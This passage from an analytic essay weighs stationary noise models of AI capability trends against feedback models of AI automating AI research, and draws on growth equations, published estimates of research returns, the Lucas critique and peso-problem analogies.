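Suppose researchers track A through ten doublings and find that each one takes 0.87 times as long as the last. These data perfectly fit a growth rate proportional to A^1.2, which would lead to a singularity if it continued. They fit equally well if the rate is proportional to A^1.2 only up to the highest level reached so far and proportional to A beyond it, in which case later growth would be exponential. Likewise, data that fit an exponent of 0.8 don't rule out a singularity, because returns could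 improve at higher levels.

Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of f, returns measured over a finite stretch can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. Whether an explosion occurs depends on f all the way to infinity, so strong growth at some levels can make up for weak growth at others. Ord's conditions on generation times and total gains also depend on every future round.

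A rising growth rate doesn't necessarily mean that A will become infinite at a finite date. If A grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, it would follow a curve like e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This curve eventually exceeds every exponential curve but is finite at every date.

Ord treats a measured exponent above 1 over some range as limited evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as limited evidence against it. It would also help to know how the exponent is changing and how far generation times could fall. But measurements of AI capability are rough, and noise could easily hide the difference between an exponent slightly above 1 and one slightly below it. After a thousandfold increase in A, an exponent of 1.02 would have raised the growth rate by 15%, while one of 0.98 would have lowered it by 13%.

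Ord's result is a bigger obstacle to predicting a singularity than to predicting the next year or two. A short forecast depends on f at levels close to the present one, where past measurements are most relevant. It still relies on returns not changing abruptly just beyond the range of the data.

### Feedback with noise

Each equation so far produces a single curve. Li and colleagues added chance by letting improvements arrive at random times. Each improvement multiplies A by 1 + h, and improvements arrive at an average rate proportional to A^(r−1). If r is above 1, the average wait between improvements gets shorter as A grows.

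In this model, randomness doesn't affect the threshold. If r is above 1, a singularity is certain, and if r is 1 or less, it is impossible. But its date is now uncertain. When every improvement has the same size, the standard deviation of the waiting time, divided by its average, is

√((1 − q)/(1 + q)), where q = (1 + h)^(1−r).

If r = 1.2, each improvement doubles A, and the first takes 12 months on average, then the average wait for the singularity is again 93 months, with a standard deviation of 24 months. If improvements of 10% gave the same average wait, the standard deviation would be only 9 months, because random variation tends to average out over many small steps. The relative uncertainty never shrinks as the singularity approaches. With improvements that double A, the standard deviation is still about 26% of the average remaining wait when that average is a year.

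Li and colleagues present such figures as illustrations, not forecasts. They assume that improvements are independent and never negative, so their threshold result might not hold if there are setbacks or if returns change.

The same idea works for a capability series like ECI, which behaves like a logarithm. If a doubling of A adds s points, the yearly equation becomes

next year's score = this year's score + μ(y) + σε,

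where y is this year's score and

μ(y) = μ₀ × 2^((r−1)(y−y₀)/s).

Here μ₀ is the drift at the starting score y₀. If r is 1, the drift stays at μ₀ and the equation is the stationary noise model. If r is above 1, the drift rises with the score.

For example, suppose a series starts at 0 with a drift of 10 points a year, 5 points represent a doubling of A, and r is 1.2. The table compares a series with no shocks to one with a single lucky jump.

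| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shocks | 0 | 10 | 23 | 42 |
| One extra jump of 10 points in year 1 | 0 | 20 | 37 | 66 |

In the stationary model, the series with the jump would stay 10 points ahead. Here its lead grows to 14 points in year 2 and 23 in year 3, because the better AI systems also speed up later research. The drift changes only once a year in this example, so the generation time is one year and the score stays finite. With continuous feedback and the same numbers, the score would reach a singularity after about 3.6 years.

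A jump has this effect only if it reflects a real improvement in AI systems rather than measurement error. The noise may also grow. In Li and colleagues' model, more frequent improvements raise the variance of a year's gain in proportion to the drift, so volatility estimated from slower years would be too low.

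## How strong the feedback is, and the odds that follow

Automated research accelerates if the ratio λ/β in Jones's equation is above 1, meaning that the benefit of extra research labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Researchers estimate this ratio from past data. The proportional growth rate of A is δL^λ A^(−β), so a growing workforce L pushes it up and a higher A pulls it down. If growth was steady over some period, the two effects must have cancelled out:

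λ × growth rate of L = β × growth rate of A.

The ratio λ/β is therefore the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of L. If a type of software becomes four times as efficient while its research workforce doubles, the ratio is 2.

Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research institute, compares them in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The central values are 0.83 for chess programs, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Of these three, only the estimate for language models has a range entirely above 1 (1.07 to 3.21).

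### Separate returns for efficiency and capability

Tadepalli replaces the single ratio with two. The efficiency returns describe how quickly AI produces more research per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do. The capability returns describe how quickly the remaining human-only tasks stop holding research back. Acceleration can sustain itself only if both are above 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people become the bottleneck. Each task gets less computing power if only capability improves, because the same total has to cover more of them.

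The denominator of both ratios is the growth of research labour. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, a logarithmic growth rate of 0.86. For efficiency growth, Tadepalli used a weighted average of four estimates, which is 0.92, so the efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. The last column of the table shows the result of using each estimate alone.

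| Evidence on efficiency | Gain per year | Weight | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Computing power to train a language model to a fixed performance | 2.7-fold | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Computing power to classify images at a fixed accuracy | 2.5-fold | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Language-model improvements that help equally at every scale | 1.1-fold | 1/6 | 0.10 |

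The last row is so low because most of the measured gains in language models came from changes that help more as models get bigger. Those gains may be hard to repeat if computing power stops growing, and all these ratios apply to that case.

For capability, Tadepalli used METR's time horizon. He assumed that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer, and that the share of working hours in tasks longer than T falls in proportion to T^(−k). With k = 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the work that people still have to do. The capability returns are then

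k × s × g_h / ((1 − σ) × g_R).

Here g_h = 1.93 is the growth rate of the horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. The factor s = 0.46 is the share of that growth due to software rather than computing power, and g_R is the 0.86 from before. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 0.61, measures how well extra work on some tasks makes up for a lack of work on others. The result is 3.45, which looks comfortably above 1.

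Two of those inputs are weakly supported, however. The value of k comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours. Fitting all tasks longer than one hour gives k = 0.52, which would cut the capability returns to about 1.4. Nobody has measured σ for AI research, so Tadepalli borrowed 0.61 from an economic model of automation. Setting σ to 0 instead would also cut the returns to about 1.4. Making both changes would cut them to about 0.5.

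### What it means when an interval includes 1

To combine these uncertainties, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs from ranges meant to cover the published evidence. The middle 95% of draws ran from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency returns and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability returns. Both were above 1 in 49% of draws. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, and data this noisy can't support a precise probability.

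The intervals leave open whether the feedback would speed progress up or let it slow down, and the speed of that change is also very uncertain. In the long run in this model, each doubling of cumulative research multiplies the growth rate by 2^(m−1), where m is the smaller of the two ratios. The 95% interval for m is 0.44 to 2.21, so each doubling could do anything from cutting the growth rate by about a third to more than doubling it. At the median of 0.99, the growth rate hardly changes, and a forecaster looking at a capability series would struggle to tell the result from a stationary trend.

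A ratio slightly above 1 is therefore weak evidence for a jump in the next year or two, even though it guarantees an eventual singularity in this model. Ord found that singularities are harder to reach than in such economic models, because those models leave out the time each round takes.

Better data could narrow the range. Efficiency growth accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether both ratios exceed 1, more than all the other inputs together. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

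### Simulating full automation

These estimates concern self-sustaining acceleration, but progress could be fast without it. If AI took over all research tomorrow, progress could jump to several times its old pace and then slow down, but the first year might still bring several years' worth of progress. Davidson and Houlden, writing for the research organisation Forethought, simulated this case. They assumed that 30 equally capable AI systems replace each human researcher at a company, with each system thinking 30 times as fast, and that computing power stays fixed from then on.

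Their simulation draws four inputs at random.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, adjusted for limited computing power | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Change in pace, in doublings, when parallel labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The second input is the ratio of λ to β, with λ reduced to reflect labour's share of research. It determines the chance that progress keeps accelerating after the initial jump. Davidson and Houlden put that chance at about 60%. They began with a measured value of 1.4 for computer vision and doubled it, because better training also makes AI systems more capable. They then raised it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. Finally, they lowered it to 1.2 in three steps, to account for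 fixed experimental computing power, fixed hardware scale and returns that worsen over time. Most of these corrections are judgements. Without the increase for improvements after the main training run, the final value would be about 0.8, below the threshold for continued acceleration. Davidson and Houlden also chose the range around 1.2, a factor of three in each direction, and the 60% follows directly from that range.

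The initial speed-up has slightly more varied support. Five AI researchers were asked directly how much overall progress would speed up, and they gave factors from 2 to 20, with a geometric mean of 5. That means a factor of 10 for software alone if software has supplied half of past progress. Their answers about each source of speed-up separately implied a factor of 28, and a simple economic model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems would already have made some of the easy improvements. Their most speculative input is the room for improvement. They compared AI training with human learning and then guessed how far both are from the best possible.

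The simulation produces at least three years of progress within one year in 57% of runs, and at least ten years of progress in 18%. Davidson and Houlden advise rounding both figures to one significant digit.

The initial speed-up alone gives almost the same probabilities, even if progress then stays at its new pace. With computing power fixed, making three years of progress in one requires software to improve six times as fast as before, because software also has to replace the half of progress that computing power used to supply. The assumed range for the initial speed-up gives this a probability of 60%, compared with 57% when later feedback is included. Making ten years of progress in one requires a factor of 20, which has a probability of 17%, compared with 18% with feedback. Doubts about the assumed range therefore apply to the 57% and 18% too.

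Davidson and Houlden also conclude that progress won't be 30 times faster without a major paradigm shift. This follows from the third input, because software with at most 16 years of improvement left can't improve by 30 years' worth. The overall result didn't change when they assumed that developers must retrain each new system from scratch, or when they assumed that automation arrives gradually.

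### Whether computing power would hold research back

The initial speed-up is large only if extra researchers can make progress without extra computing power for experiments. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising laboratory would raise its ratio of computing power to researchers if computing power became 1% cheaper relative to researchers. If the elasticity is zero, the laboratory needs the two in fixed proportions, so extra researchers add nothing without extra computing power.

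The usual formula gives the combined research input as

(½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

L and C are labour and computing power relative to today, and the equal weights are only for illustration. The table shows how much the research input grows when labour rises and computing power stays the same.

| Elasticity σ | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
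| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 30 |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | about 300 |

The last column uses Davidson and Houlden's 900-fold increase in labour (30 copies at 30 times the speed). They assumed an elasticity of 1, but at 0.5 the extra labour would at most double software progress. Even if computing power kept growing at its usual rate, a year would then bring at most 1.5 years of progress, which is short of two.

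In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity from how AI companies responded to changes in relative prices. They got 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when they counted all the computing power used for research. Counting frontier-scale experiments instead gave −0.10 (standard error 0.18), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two estimates differ from each other, and from the value of 1 that Davidson and Houlden used, by several standard errors.

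The disagreement comes from whether the input is defined as total computing power or as the number of full-scale experiments it allows. As computing power got cheaper, companies bought far more of it per researcher, which looks like easy substitution. But their largest models grew too, and a laboratory with ten times as much computing power can run no more full-scale experiments than before if its largest model takes ten times as much to train. Measured in full-scale experiments, companies hardly changed the mix of inputs. The right answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, which price data don't show.

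Sceptics about small experiments expect any burst of faster progress to be short. Davidson and Houlden cite Erdil and Barnett (2025), who doubt that a software-driven explosion could continue beyond a tenfold gain in algorithms. At recent rates, a tenfold gain in effective compute is about one year of AI progress, so such a burst could not produce three years of progress by itself. Davidson and Houlden expect the explosion to continue through at least several tenfold gains.

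A direct experiment could help. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. This would be expensive, so they propose using AI labour instead of people. An even cheaper option they propose is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The paper, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, describes their earlier findings as inconclusive.

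In the table, doubling labour gives 1.41 times the research input at an elasticity of 1 and 1.47 times at 2.58. Managers could hardly judge so small a difference, which suggests a problem with the cheapest version. A tenfold increase in labour separates the two elasticities much better, and AI labour may be the only affordable way to test an increase that large.

### The case that the loop is too weak

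Cunningham and colleagues also estimated the strength of the loop as it stands today, with people still doing much of the research. They multiplied three quantities:

- the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort, which they put at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year;
- the percentage rise in research effort from one more ECI point;
- the number of ECI points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7), which they put at 6.5.

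The loop sustains an acceleration if the product of the two quantities is above 1, with the second written as a fraction. The first is 6.5, so each extra ECI point has to raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Based on reported productivity gains among AI engineers, the estimated figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten ECI points, productivity would grow fourfold at 15% per point and 2.4 times at 9%.

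This puts the current loop at about 60% of the strength it needs, although the evidence suggests that it has been getting stronger. The result also depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which published estimates put at anywhere from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. At 10-fold, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. But if total research effort is growing faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort achieves less, and the threshold rises. One possible sign of faster growth is OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI rose 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors describe the calibration as "very loose" and say that they can't rule out an extended, rapid acceleration.

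In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology forecaster and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) is more confident that the loop is weak. He calculates that it would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His chart of the loop's strength cites the model of Cunningham and colleagues, but their own figures imply a factor of only about 1.7, so the two estimates presumably differ mostly because of the numbers put into the model. Naam still expects very rapid AI progress and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

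The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's supporting arguments, including that AI research has diminishing returns, so each gain in capability produces a smaller speed-up. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whom Smith also cites, likewise find that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last.

AI progress can accelerate even if each doubling of efficiency takes more research labour than the last. In the earlier illustration with λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, researchers need 64% more labour after each doubling to find the next one in the same time. But each doubling also supplies twice as much AI labour, which more than covers the increase. Diminishing returns rule out acceleration only if they are strong enough to push the ratio below 1, and the estimates differ on whether they are.

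Naam's point about other resources is stronger. Past algorithmic progress came while training computing power grew four- to fivefold a year, and nobody knows how much of that progress would have happened without the extra computing power. Cunningham and colleagues agree that power supplies, capital or slow economic growth could eventually limit computing power. But better AI also earns revenue that pays for more chips. This economic loop could add to the acceleration, though Cunningham and colleagues expect it to work more slowly than the software loop.

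Naam also argues from OpenAI's data that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in an essay that Smith quotes, replies that AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but has since solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics because in both, AI systems can check their answers and practise thousands of times. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) accepts that current models' lack of basic learning abilities limits their productivity, but still expects superintelligence by 2030.

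The comparison with mathematics probably holds for only some parts of AI research. It is easy to check whether code runs faster, but judging a new model design may take a large training run. Cunningham and colleagues show how this difference could produce a temporary spurt in progress. Suppose training has two necessary stages that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage became free, total efficiency would only double. Progress could not accelerate further until AI could improve the other stage too.

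Naam sees no sign of acceleration so far, although METR has since guessed that AI caused most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic. Even if there were no sign of it, that would be weak evidence about the effects of full automation, because the feedback loop can be too weak to accelerate progress while people do much of the research and become strong enough once AI does all of it.

### From the strength of the loop to a dated forecast

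The Forethought simulation begins at full automation, so its 57% is conditional on full automation happening. To estimate the probability of fast progress by a given date, a forecaster has to multiply the 57% by the chance that full automation arrives in time, then add the chance of fast progress without it.

The pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked directly for the chance that the pace of AI progress would triple before 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. If the pace could triple only through full automation, and did so in 57% of cases with full automation, these answers would imply chances of about 35% and 14% that full automation arrives early enough. The comparison is crude because the survey required two fast years instead of one and counted progress from any source.

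Full automation may not be necessary to meet the looser threshold of two years' progress in one. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate and supplies half of normal progress, software progress has to be three times as fast. Partial automation could achieve that, even with a returns ratio below 1, if it raised research output quickly enough.

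## Whether past volatility is relevant when the mechanism changes

A forecast that accounts for AI speeding up AI research depends on quantities that nobody has measured well, whereas a stationary noise model can be fitted to past scores alone. The noise model could be the better guide if AI keeps developing like other technologies, but it could fail badly if AI systems take over the research that people did while those scores were rising.

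### Why the record might be enough

Several technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data went through a structural break, a date at which the trend itself changes. The model has no term for such breaks, but the hindcast errors still had roughly the predicted size and distribution, even though the breaks added to them. Farmer and Lafond concluded, without using any information about why each technology got cheaper, that breaks are "not so large and so common" that they make forecasting impossible. Anyone who expects AI to depart from its trend therefore has to explain why that break would be larger than the ones in the test.

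The test is only limited evidence that the method can handle breaks. Farmer and Lafond chose the carry-over parameter to match the errors, so it probably absorbed some of the breaks' effect. The test also measures performance across many technologies, so a forecaster who cares about only one could still face an unusually bad break.

Computing already had feedback, since engineers have long used computers to design better computers. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that processors with over two billion transistors are too complex for people to design without software. Each generation of chips therefore helped produce the next, yet progress stayed close to exponential for decades. But Farmer and Lafond mention two studies that found faster than exponential improvement in computing, which suggests that Moore's law is a good approximation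 only for spans of up to about 50 years. Design software also left most of the thinking to people, so this feedback may have been much weaker than it would be if AI did the research.

The economist Robin Hanson, whom Yudkowsky quotes, adds that it is "way too easy" to invent new mechanisms and theories. Hanson wants people to test them on familiar cases before applying them to remote ones. The feedback equation, for example, produces anything from a slowdown to a singularity with plausible inputs, so a forecaster can choose inputs that support almost any expectation.

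### Choosing what to compare AI with

Psychologists call an estimate based on similar past cases an outside view, and one based on the details of the case at hand an inside view. Outside views are often more accurate. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), a blog post by Yudkowsky, describes a study of Japanese students who expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline. They finished one day before it, as they said they had with earlier essays.

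The right set of past cases (the reference class) is obvious for essays but not for AI, where the candidate sets lead to very different forecasts.

| What to compare AI with | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Other technologies | The trend continues, with noise |
| Earlier changes in the growth of brains, populations and economies | Growth moves to a much faster rate |
| The origin of life and the start of human engineering | A change too large for past trends to be any guide |
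| Past predictions of a new world | Nothing unusual happens |

Hanson proposed the second comparison, which is with earlier changes in growth rates. By his figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, and the number of farmers doubled every 860 years. The industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. He inferred that the next change would take a few years at most and bring a doubling time of between a week and a month. A forecaster who takes this outside view can predict a change in growth rate, and so reject stationarity, without any theory of how AI research works. But four growth modes in 600 million years are a poor basis for estimating the odds of a change in any particular year, and Yudkowsky doubts that they can support such a specific doubling time.

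Yudkowsky calls this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". Essays are easy to forecast because a new essay differs from the old ones no more than they differ from each other, and Yudkowsky thinks this isn't true of self-improving AI. Hanson replied in the comments that the two views lie on a continuum. He argued that the important question is how well grounded each side's concepts are, and that people can judge this partly from the track record of those who used concepts such as "self-improving" before.

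### The Lucas critique

Economists faced a similar dispute in the 1970s. They had found that output was higher and unemployment lower in years of high inflation, and some inferred that permanent inflation would keep output high. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that the relation would break down if policymakers tried to exploit it.

In one of Lucas's examples, businesses produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because they can't tell at first whether demand has risen for their own product or all prices are going up. Suppose everyone expects 2% inflation, and each unexpected percentage point raises output by 0.5%. In the data, years with 4% inflation will have output 1% above trend. If the government then aims for 4% every year, hoping to make that gain permanent, the gain will disappear once businesses expect 4%. The fitted relation was accurate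 under the old policy, so more data from that period would only have made the government more confident that the gain would last.

Lucas concluded that success in short-term forecasting is no evidence about what happens after a change of policy. The forecasting models of the time worked well partly because economists kept adjusting them. Economists ignored data from before 1947, refitted their equations often, and shifted a forecast up or down after several errors in the same direction. Lucas compared this practice to using a model whose parameters follow a random walk. Such a model can forecast the near future accurately even though its long-run uncertainty has no limit. Epoch AI made a similar adjustment to its straight-line forecast by using only scores from after reasoning models arrived. This helps a forecaster follow a change that has already begun, but it doesn't give the odds that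 a new change will begin.

Yudkowsky applies the critique to Moore's law. The law describes how quickly human engineers improved chips, so it should change if the engineers do. As an extreme case, he imagines minds that run a million times as fast as human ones and do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. They might have to wait for factories and experiments, but it would be strange if each new generation of chips still took them 18 months.

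The old trend could continue only if improvements got harder at the same rate as the engineers got better. Yudkowsky finds this coincidence implausible and argues that if difficulty rose steeply enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers could not have achieved exponential progress either. That argument leaves out the growing number of engineers, which can sustain an exponential trend even when returns are too low for AI to keep accelerating progress. But Yudkowsky also reports that the computing power of Intel's chips doubled faster than the company's investment in developing them, which suggests a returns ratio above 1 for chips. For AI software, some estimates are above 1 and others are below it.

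Even with a ratio of exactly 1, a sudden increase in research labour would raise the growth rate and keep it at the new level. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore better evidence for a faster trend than for indefinite acceleration.

Lucas also limited the critique in ways that favour the noise model. Lucas wrote that the critique is "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting, and added in a footnote that a random walk is probably a good description of how technological change shifts production, though people were then doing the research behind that change. But Lucas warned that some policies, such as a temporary tax, alter behaviour immediately. If AI takes over research gradually, a noise model could remain accurate for a year or two at a time, but a rapid takeover could make even next year's forecast wrong.

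### When the feared event is missing from the data

Even if the underlying process stays the same, past data can also mislead because a rare event has not happened yet. Economists call this a peso problem. In the early 1970s, Mexico kept its currency at a fixed rate against the dollar, but traders accepted a lower price for pesos to be delivered later because they feared a devaluation. They seemed wrong for years, until Mexico devalued in 1976.

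The Philadelphia Fed's *Understanding Asset Values* (2000) explains that a sound market can look flawed when its prices allow for an extreme outcome. Krasker (1980), in *The ‘peso problem’ in testing the efficiency of forward exchange markets*, showed that a small chance of a large change can invalidate the standard tests of whether traders use information well. Earlier researchers had concluded that the forward market between German marks and British pounds was inefficient during Germany's hyperinflation. Krasker applied a different test to data from the period and reached the opposite conclusion.

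The same problem affects estimates of volatility. If an event has a 5% chance of happening each year, a ten-year record has a 60% chance of containing no example of it. Volatility estimated from a record without the event may be right for ordinary years but doesn't account for the event.

Rietz (1988), in *The Equity Risk Premium*, proposed that American shares had earned so much more than safe assets because shareholders were being compensated for the risk of "crashes that happened not to occur". From 1889 to 1978, shares returned 6.98% a year and safe assets 0.80%. Mehra and Prescott had found that a standard economic model could explain a gap of at most about 0.4 percentage points. Rietz added a small chance of a severe crash to their model. In one version, a 0.1% chance each year that output would fall to half its normal level was enough to produce returns close to the actual ones.

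A crash with a 0.1% yearly chance would be absent from 91% of 90-year records, so that chance is hard to distinguish from zero even with 90 years of data. Rietz's explanation is therefore possible but hard to test. Mehra and Prescott rejected it in their reply, *The equity risk premium* (1988).

Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, thought that most economists doubted Rietz's explanation because it seemed to need disasters more frequent and severe than the real ones. Barro models output as a random walk with drift, as Farmer and Lafond model costs, but adds a term that is zero in most years and sharply negative in a disaster. He estimated how often disasters happen from the 20th-century records of 35 countries, which had 60 falls of at least 15% in output per person, or 1.7% per country per year. The average fall was 29%. The United States had only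 one such fall, the Great Depression. The 60 cases are not independent, since 47 of them come from the two world wars and the Depression, but they are much better evidence than a single case.

Widening the sample is harder for AI than for national output. One attempt is to include the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied, but none of them did its own research. Earlier self-improving AI programs such as Eurisko are more similar, but were far smaller in scale. Years without a large change are also weaker evidence about AI than about national output. A war or financial crisis could have struck in any year, but GPT-2, with its time horizon of two seconds, could not have sped up AI research in 2019, so the lack of a speed-up that year is no evidence of how often speed-ups will occur once they are possible.

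The finance models also describe only one of the two kinds of surprise, a one-time shock. After a crash in Rietz's model, growth immediately returns to normal, although output stays below its old path. Barro treats a lasting slowdown separately, as a change in the growth parameter. Adding rare jumps to a noise model of AI progress would therefore improve its estimate of the odds of a single exceptional year, but the model still wouldn't allow for a lasting change in the growth rate.

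### The same past with two different futures

Two processes can have identical records, and therefore the same fitted drift and volatility, but respond differently to further progress. Suppose a series starts at 0 and gains 8, 12, 9, 13 and 8 points in its first five years. Its score is now 50, its estimated drift is 10 and its estimated volatility is about 2.3.

In one process, the drift is always 10. In the other, AI systems that score below 50 are too weak to affect research, but above 50 the drift doubles every 20 points. The table shows what happens if there are no further shocks and the drift changes only once a year.

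| | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 8 | Year 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift stays at 10 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Drift rises with the score | 50 | 60 | 74 | 97 | 149 |

At the end of year 5, a noise model gives each process about a 0.9% chance of gaining at least 20 points in the next year. This is reasonable for both, because the drift is still 10. In year 8, however, the second process gains 23 points even with no noise. A good forecast for year 6 is no evidence that the same model will work in year 8, which is Lucas's point about short-term success.

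No statistical method could have found the difference in the first five years of scores, because the feedback had not started. Evidence would have had to come from elsewhere, such as measurements of how much AI contributes to research. If the feedback had been present from the start, the scores might have contained a gradual acceleration that a forecaster could detect.

### How the two approaches differ in practice

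Both approaches can give odds of two years of progress in one year, but they lead to different expectations about when this might happen and what would follow.

| | Stationary noise model | Feedback model |
|---|---|---|
| Main inputs | Past scores | Returns to research, AI's share of the work, computing power, generation time |
| Chance of the outcome in a given year | The same every year | Rises as AI takes over more research |
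| Expected progress after a jump | Back to the old rate | Faster than before, if the jump made AI better at research |
| Suitable preparation | Enough slack to absorb one fast year | Early warning, and plans for several fast years in a row |

If a noise model gives a constant 0.1% chance each year that the pace of progress doubles, the chance of at least one such year in a decade is about 1%. The chance of keeping up a doubled pace for several years is far smaller, since good and bad shocks tend to cancel out. Feedback reverses this pattern. Suppose the chance that feedback starts is 1% in the first year and doubles each year after that. The chance that it starts within five years is then 28%, compared with 5% if the yearly chance had stayed at 1%.

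A company or government that falls a year behind after a single jump in AI progress can catch up later, but if the drift has doubled, it will fall further behind every year. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend preparing for several possible futures, much as military planners prepare for unlikely attacks. They suggest setting clear triggers for revising plans, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. They consider how much AI speeds up AI research to be the most relevant early indicator of rapid gains. AI companies are best placed to measure this, but competition may discourage them from sharing the results. The indicator would be useless under a pure noise model, in which shocks arrive without warning.

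### Putting both into one forecast

A forecaster who isn't sure which approach is right can combine them. As an illustration, suppose the noise model gives a 0.1% probability of two years' progress in the coming year. There is also a 5% chance that feedback is active, in which case the outcome has a 40% probability. The total is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 40% = 0.095% + 2% ≈ 2.1%.

Noise contributes only about a twentieth of this total. Halving the noise model's probability would therefore barely change the total, whereas halving the chance that feedback is active would almost halve it. With these numbers, feedback contributes more than noise unless its chance of being active is below about 1 in 400.

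| Noise price | Chance that feedback is active | Total probability | Share from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.5% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2.1% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 8.1% | 1% |
| 1% | 5% | 3.0% | 32% |
| 9% | 5% | 10.6% | 81% |

The last row uses the noise estimate from the three most recent yearly changes in the best ECI score. Noise dominates the forecast in that row, so critics of noise models can't assume that noise is always a minor part of the risk. But the estimate treats the 2024 acceleration as a random shock, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

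How much a forecaster should learn from a jump also depends on how likely noise alone was to produce it. Suppose the forecaster starts with a 5% chance that feedback is active, and two years of progress then arrive in one. If noise alone had a 0.1% chance of producing that jump, the chance that feedback is active rises to about 95%. If noise alone had a 9% chance, it rises only to 19%. A year without a jump lowers it from 5% to about 3% in either case.

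### How much depends on judgement

The obvious weakness of this calculation is that the 5% is not based on any data. Farmer and Lafond warn that experts may share the same information, follow one another or have a stake in the answer. Judgements can also differ widely, as those of experts and superforecasters did in METR's pilot survey.

Leaving feedback out is still a judgement, because it means setting the 5% to zero. The odds from the noise model also depend on choices, such as how many past years to use.

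Hindcasts can show whether events that a noise model gives a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time, but nobody can run that check on the chance that AI feedback is active. A forecaster can at least report a range. In the table's first three rows, chances of feedback from 1% to 20% give total probabilities from 0.5% to 8.1%. The range is wide, but even its lower end is five times the noise model's probability. The forecaster can also split the judgement about feedback into parts on which there is some evidence, such as how much research AI already does and whether a shortage of computing power would hold it back.

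A noise model remains useful alongside such judgements. Farmer and Lafond present their model as a benchmark for other methods and recommend using it together with expert opinion. A noise model describes what to expect if the process stays the same, and can be used to estimate how unlikely a surprising result would be. In a series with a known drift of 10 points a year and a volatility of 3, a gain of at least 19 happens in about one year in 740, so it would be a good reason to look for a change in how the research works.

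The noise model can also help check inside views. Yudkowsky concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, and a feedback model with several adjustable inputs can easily fit the past without predicting anything. Its supporters could make hindcasts from the same dates as the noise model and compare the errors. If the feedback model predicted an acceleration that never came, they would have to explain why. They might reasonably answer that AI did little of the research at the time, but then those years of scores couldn't confirm the feedback model, and they would need direct evidence of how much AI now contributes.

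## Earlier self-improving AI programs and what they gained

A feedback model is easier to trust if this kind of feedback has worked before. Since the 1970s, researchers have built programs that improve themselves or other AI systems, and the results give some idea of how soon the gains run out.

A useful measure is the loop gain, which is the improvement from one round divided by the improvement from the round before. Suppose the first round raises a score by 10 points and the loop gain is 0.3. The second round then adds 3 points, the third 0.9 and the fourth 0.27. The total approaches

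10 / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 14.3 points,

or 1.43 times the first gain. That is an ordinary improvement. On a chart of AI capabilities, it would look like one jump followed by a return to the old rate.

| Loop gain | Total after 3 rounds (first gain = 1) | After 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.39 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
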